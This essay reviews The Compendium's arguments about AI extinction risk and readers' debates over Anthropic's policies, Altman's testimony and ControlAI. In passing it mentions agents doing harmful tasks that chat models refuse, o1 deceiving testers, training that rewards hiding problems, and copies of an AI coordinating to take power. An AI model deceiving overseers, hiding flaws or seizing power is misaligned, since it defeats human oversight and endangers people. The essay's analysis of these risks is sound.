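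In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev set private motives aside and study how competing stories about AI affect regulation. This approach makes sense for understanding laws, because a story can influence a regulator even if the person telling it does not believe it. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular company would stop if its leaders learned that AGI was deadly.

Even a single well-documented decision can have several plausible motives. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. Metz and colleagues add that he was angry about losing DeepMind to Google. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk had lost a power struggle at the company and was suing out of "sour grapes". Musk also testified that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself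 as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He may have been afraid of AI, jealous of Google and eager to be in charge at the same time. Musk has talked about his reasons for years, but Page has not given his side of the argument, so anyone who calls Page a zealot has to rely on other people's memories of a party conversation.

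## What does it accuse AI companies and the safety community of, and how did readers respond?

Besides guessing at motives, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues accuse companies and safety researchers of specific actions, which outsiders can check more easily. They write that the companies racing to AGI have "co-opted" many efforts to make AI safe and to govern it, and that these companies undermine regulation, cut corners on safety and stoke conflict between nations to justify racing. Most replies came from readers of the announcement on LessWrong, some of whom went through the document passage by passage.

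### Safety research that helps the race

The Compendium objects to two kinds of technical research. Interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer how AI systems work, and The Compendium says companies can use what they learn to race faster. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. The Compendium calls it "whack-a-mole" because developers train away each problem as it appears, which rewards hiding problems over solving them. It also says this research helps Anthropic build chatbots, which bring in steady revenue.

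One reader thought The Compendium argued its case against AI safety research badly. The reader couldn't see how interpretability would speed up the race, unless the point was that it makes companies look safe and wins them trust. The reader also thought it was unfair to call scalable oversight "whack-a-mole", because it covers so many strategies.

Another reader asked what evidence The Compendium had, since models that learn to avoid bad behaviour seem to avoid it in new situations too. A researcher replied with three recent papers, including one of their own. All three found that chat models which refuse to explain how to do something harmful may still do it when working as agents with access to tools. Someone pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85 per cent of cases, and the researcher agreed that some smarter models did better. The training therefore carried over to agents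 unevenly, which is a weakness in the method, though a smaller one than The Compendium describes.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its alignment techniques are often economically valuable. It also notes a long debate about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, "really" was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, because later safety techniques depended on it. The same technique can make AI both safer and more profitable, so its profitability doesn't determine whether it counts as safety research. The dispute is about whether the added safety is worth faster AI development, which Anthropic calls a "balancing act".

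### Promises that a company can rewrite

Under a responsible scaling policy, a company commits to adding safeguards when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. The Compendium calls this approach reactive and says it reverses the usual burden of proof, since most areas of law require safeguards before harm occurs. It also says a frightening incident is unlikely to make anyone act, because people tend to explain away each advance in AI afterward. It objects that these policies contain no plan for government enforcement and that companies can amend them as they see fit.

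A reader replied that the policies are proactive, because the company defines a level of capability and the tests for it before any model reaches that level, and must have safeguards ready when one does. The reader agreed that the lack of enforcement was bad, but thought it made sense for Anthropic to revise its policy as it learned what worked, because governments might one day turn it into law. The reader said they were assuming that Anthropic is reasonable.

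The reader was right about the timing, at least on paper, but the complaint about rewriting has held up well. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said that if the company believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them." In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. No law prevented this, and for anyone who wants to stop the race, the commitment to pause was the most important part of the policy.

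In 2023, Anthropic had also said that if making AI safe turned out to be essentially impossible, it would gather evidence of this and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Leahy wants company leaders to sound that alarm now, whereas Anthropic would wait for the evidence. Anthropic admits that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot.

### The quotation from Anthropic

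*The Compendium* says that Anthropic contradicted itself when it released Claude and described it as pushing the state of the art. As evidence, it quotes a sentence from *Core views on AI safety* in which the company says it mostly keeps "this kind of work" to itself to avoid speeding up AI capabilities progress.

In the full passage, "this kind of work" means research that makes AI systems generally better at tasks, for example by making language models more efficient. The sentence is about publishing research that competitors could use. A company can release a model without explaining how the model was made, so releasing Claude did not break this promise. A reader of the announcement noticed the problem and posted the missing lines.

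Those lines also give The Compendium some support. Anthropic went on to say that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only once it was less far ahead of what the public could already use. Many people would take this to mean that Anthropic avoids releasing models that push the public frontier forward. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying roughly that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race.

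A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* later asked whether Anthropic had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. *The Compendium* could fairly have accused Anthropic of giving up its earlier restraint, but the sentence it quoted doesn't support that accusation.

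### Altman, Blumenthal and the tobacco playbook

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that AI companies use "the exact same playbook" as tobacco, asbestos and oil companies. A company that benefits from the status quo can stall by asking for more studies, proposing committees and talking about controversy, without having to win the argument. He compared calls for more AI evaluations to calls for more research on lung cancer in smokers.

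Leahy's example was Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In Leahy's version, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line and said he assumed Altman meant jobs, and Altman answered, "yes, of course, Senator."

The official U.S. transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, differs. Blumenthal quoted the line and said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern. Altman never said that he had meant jobs, but he talked mostly about them. He expected a significant effect on jobs that was hard to predict, thought the jobs of the future would be better, and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature".

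Gary Marcus, a scientist who was also testifying, then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told them what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction.

So Leahy got the words wrong in a way that makes Altman look worse. In Leahy's version, Altman misleads a senator outright, while in the transcript Altman avoids the subject. The evasion still supports Leahy's wider point, because Altman had two chances to explain what he had written but didn't.

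The comparison with tobacco has its own problems, since cigarette companies did not advertise their product as a possible threat to humanity. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes how cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. He thinks AI companies are doing "something radically different" by flooding the debate with potential future risks.

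A company can, however, talk about distant dangers and still resist rules that would bind it now. *OpenAI policy plan*, a critical essay, says that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, and threatened to leave the European market. One reader of The Compendium thought its authors would need to check what the Act said before calling this inconsistent with OpenAI's support for regulation. That seems fair, since a company can want regulation and still object to a badly written law.

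*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) comes closer to Leahy's complaint about evaluations. It argues that companies can use safety tests and alignment techniques to steer regulators from legal requirements towards voluntary standards. If so, good safety research could delay regulation even when the researchers are sincere.

### Warning of extinction but opposing a ban

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that people from the safety movement often confuse policymakers in Washington by telling them that AI could kill everybody, then saying no when asked whether to ban it. He counts some of these people among those who would let the right company build AGI.

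People can believe the warning and still oppose a ban, for example because they think it would fail or is too early. One reader of the announcement hoped that humanity would agree not to build godlike AI without enormous assurances, but was more optimistic about AGI, which The Compendium also opposes building. This is a disagreement about where to stop, and it doesn't imply that either side is hiding anything.

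Others may not see what else they can do. A commenter called Akash sometimes hears people say they know evaluations and scaling policies aren't enough, but that the alternative seems to be despair. He didn't think The Compendium would win them over, because it calls AI the most important issue in the world and then tells readers "to post on Twitter and talk to your friends". He knew of about ten people who had left technical research in the past year to help policymakers understand AI, and thought they were probably having far more impact. One co-author agreed that the next version should suggest bigger projects. The same co-author called government jobs "good and necessary", but said the co-authors had different views on governance.

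Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, made the charge more sharply. He argued that for ten years the community has kept finding alternatives to telling politicians and the public plainly about extinction. For example, an investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or test models for an outside organisation, and a policy expert can work for a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. Experts had told him that politicians could not hear about such things. ControlAI then briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign.

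A critic commenting on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The critic looked up five of those 35 and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. Lake talked a lot about experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models, so even ControlAI's best example relied on the kind of work that Alfour was dismissing.

Alfour answered that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to, and that people who believe in extinction risk should say so because honesty matters in itself. He said he was not reporting on ControlAI's effectiveness. The 112 signatures are good evidence that lawmakers will listen, but much weaker evidence that ControlAI's approach works better than testing models. As another commenter noted, signing a vague statement is easier than passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

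A commenter called Habryka also questioned ControlAI's honesty, saying its earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the danger and guessing that the real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He had admitted in the post that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects to get funding, and only later focused on extinction.

### Does the document show that AI would kill us?

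Many readers who accepted that AI might be dangerous still thought The Compendium made a poor case for the risk of extinction. One said the only real argument was the analogy with a smarter species, and that a sceptic could finish the document thinking it "sounds like a nice story". This reader believed nobody had a detailed, convincing argument, and wanted The Compendium to say openly that it wasn't offering one. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the analogy, arguing that as humans became more intelligent, they began to value animals, set up nature reserves and even try to bring back the mammoth.

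The most useful complaint was that the argument skips a step. The Compendium ends one chapter by asking why godlike AI would not care about humans, and leaves the answer to the next. That chapter explains why alignment is hard, but not why an imperfectly aligned AI would be indifferent to people. Today's chatbots understand many human values and usually act as if they were at least somewhat aligned. The reader who made the complaint wanted to know why a small difference in values would do so much more harm in a more powerful system.

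That reader had a partial answer. Language models first learn to imitate many kinds of characters, and developers then train them not to play the bad ones. A malicious prompt, or a situation that resembles a story about rogue AI, might bring a bad character back. This danger is more specific than indifference, and it could arise even if the AI's ordinary values were close to ours.

The authors admitted that several people had found this part of the document too thin and said they were working on it. They had heard this complaint much more often from very technical readers than from non-technical ones. But one reader reported that friends and family nearly always began by asking why an AGI would do something so extreme, and advised the authors to acknowledge that question early. An author replied that they would consider it, but that hedging can make writers sound less certain than they are.

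Readers also questioned the argument that alignment is too hard. The Compendium says people would first have to reconcile the values of different cultures, but one reader suggested aligning AI to a constitution instead, with procedures for settling conflicts and amending the constitution. Another rejected the comparison of human reviewers to preschoolers checking the work of a million Einsteins. This reader expected the task to be more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones who have to show their unfinished thinking. That could work if AI improves gradually, but it would be much harder if AI went from human level to far beyond it in weeks, as The Compendium predicts.

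A commenter called Meme Machine disputed the principle that powerful entities control weaker ones. He argued that armies could overthrow most governments, yet most countries don't suffer constant coup attempts, and that a small person can drive a huge truck. He saw no reason why a powerful AI would lack a "cockpit" from which people could steer it. Someone replied that an army is not a single agent, and that generals who ordered a coup in the United States would need the cooperation of subordinates, who would report them.

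A third commenter asked why this would not apply to AI, since a billion copies of a future model would also have to coordinate, avoid detection and keep control afterwards. The commenter expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but thought they might get it lawfully as human institutions adapted to them.

One main reply was that copies of one model share nearly the same values, so they could coordinate far better than soldiers can. The other was that human laws partly depend on people being worth more as workers and trading partners than as victims. If AI made human labour worthless, that protection would disappear, and people would keep their property only if the AIs cared about them.

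The commenter's lawful transition is not very reassuring either, since human influence would still decline and people might end up like stray cats and dogs. By this stage both sides expected AI to become more powerful than humans. They disagreed about whether law, trade and tradition could then keep humans alive, and The Compendium's analogy with extinct species can't settle that question.

### Corrections, tone and reach

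Besides the figure for electricity, readers corrected the cost of training GPT-2, an early language model. The authors had written that training it cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) could now be trained for $20. A reader pointed out that the 2019 figure was for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, which now cost about $250 to train. By those figures, the cost had fallen about 170-fold rather than over 2,000-fold. The authors admitted that they had mixed up the sizes and promised to correct the error.

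The authors were less sure about o1, an OpenAI model. The Compendium had cited people's doubts about reports that o1 was deceptive as an example of explaining away danger. A reader said the doubts were reasonable because the testers were measuring what o1 could do and had induced the deception. The authors had heard this from a handful of people and agreed to reread the evidence.

Readers also disagreed about the tone. One objected to the phrase "machines of hateful competition", because The Compendium's argument requires only that the machines be indifferent. The same reader objected to a quotation about the triumph of evil, which could suggest that AI developers mean to do harm. An author replied that the prologue's adversarial tone was deliberate. Another reader thought that opening the introduction with human evolution would put off perhaps 40 per cent of Americans. Others answered that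 evolution is true, and a former creationist thought that removing the passage wouldn't help, because most religious conservatives deny that humanity can go extinct.

Meme Machine predicted that The Compendium would not reach a large audience, and there is little sign that it did. The announcement on the effective altruism forum drew one comment, a question about a footnote. The Buddhism and AI Initiative used The Compendium as one of three sources for its history of the AGI movement, but much of the other follow-up came from the authors and their organisations. Alfour lists it among the texts that ControlAI has written for ordinary readers, but the evidence he shares most often is a statement on extinction risk that heads of AI companies signed, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.
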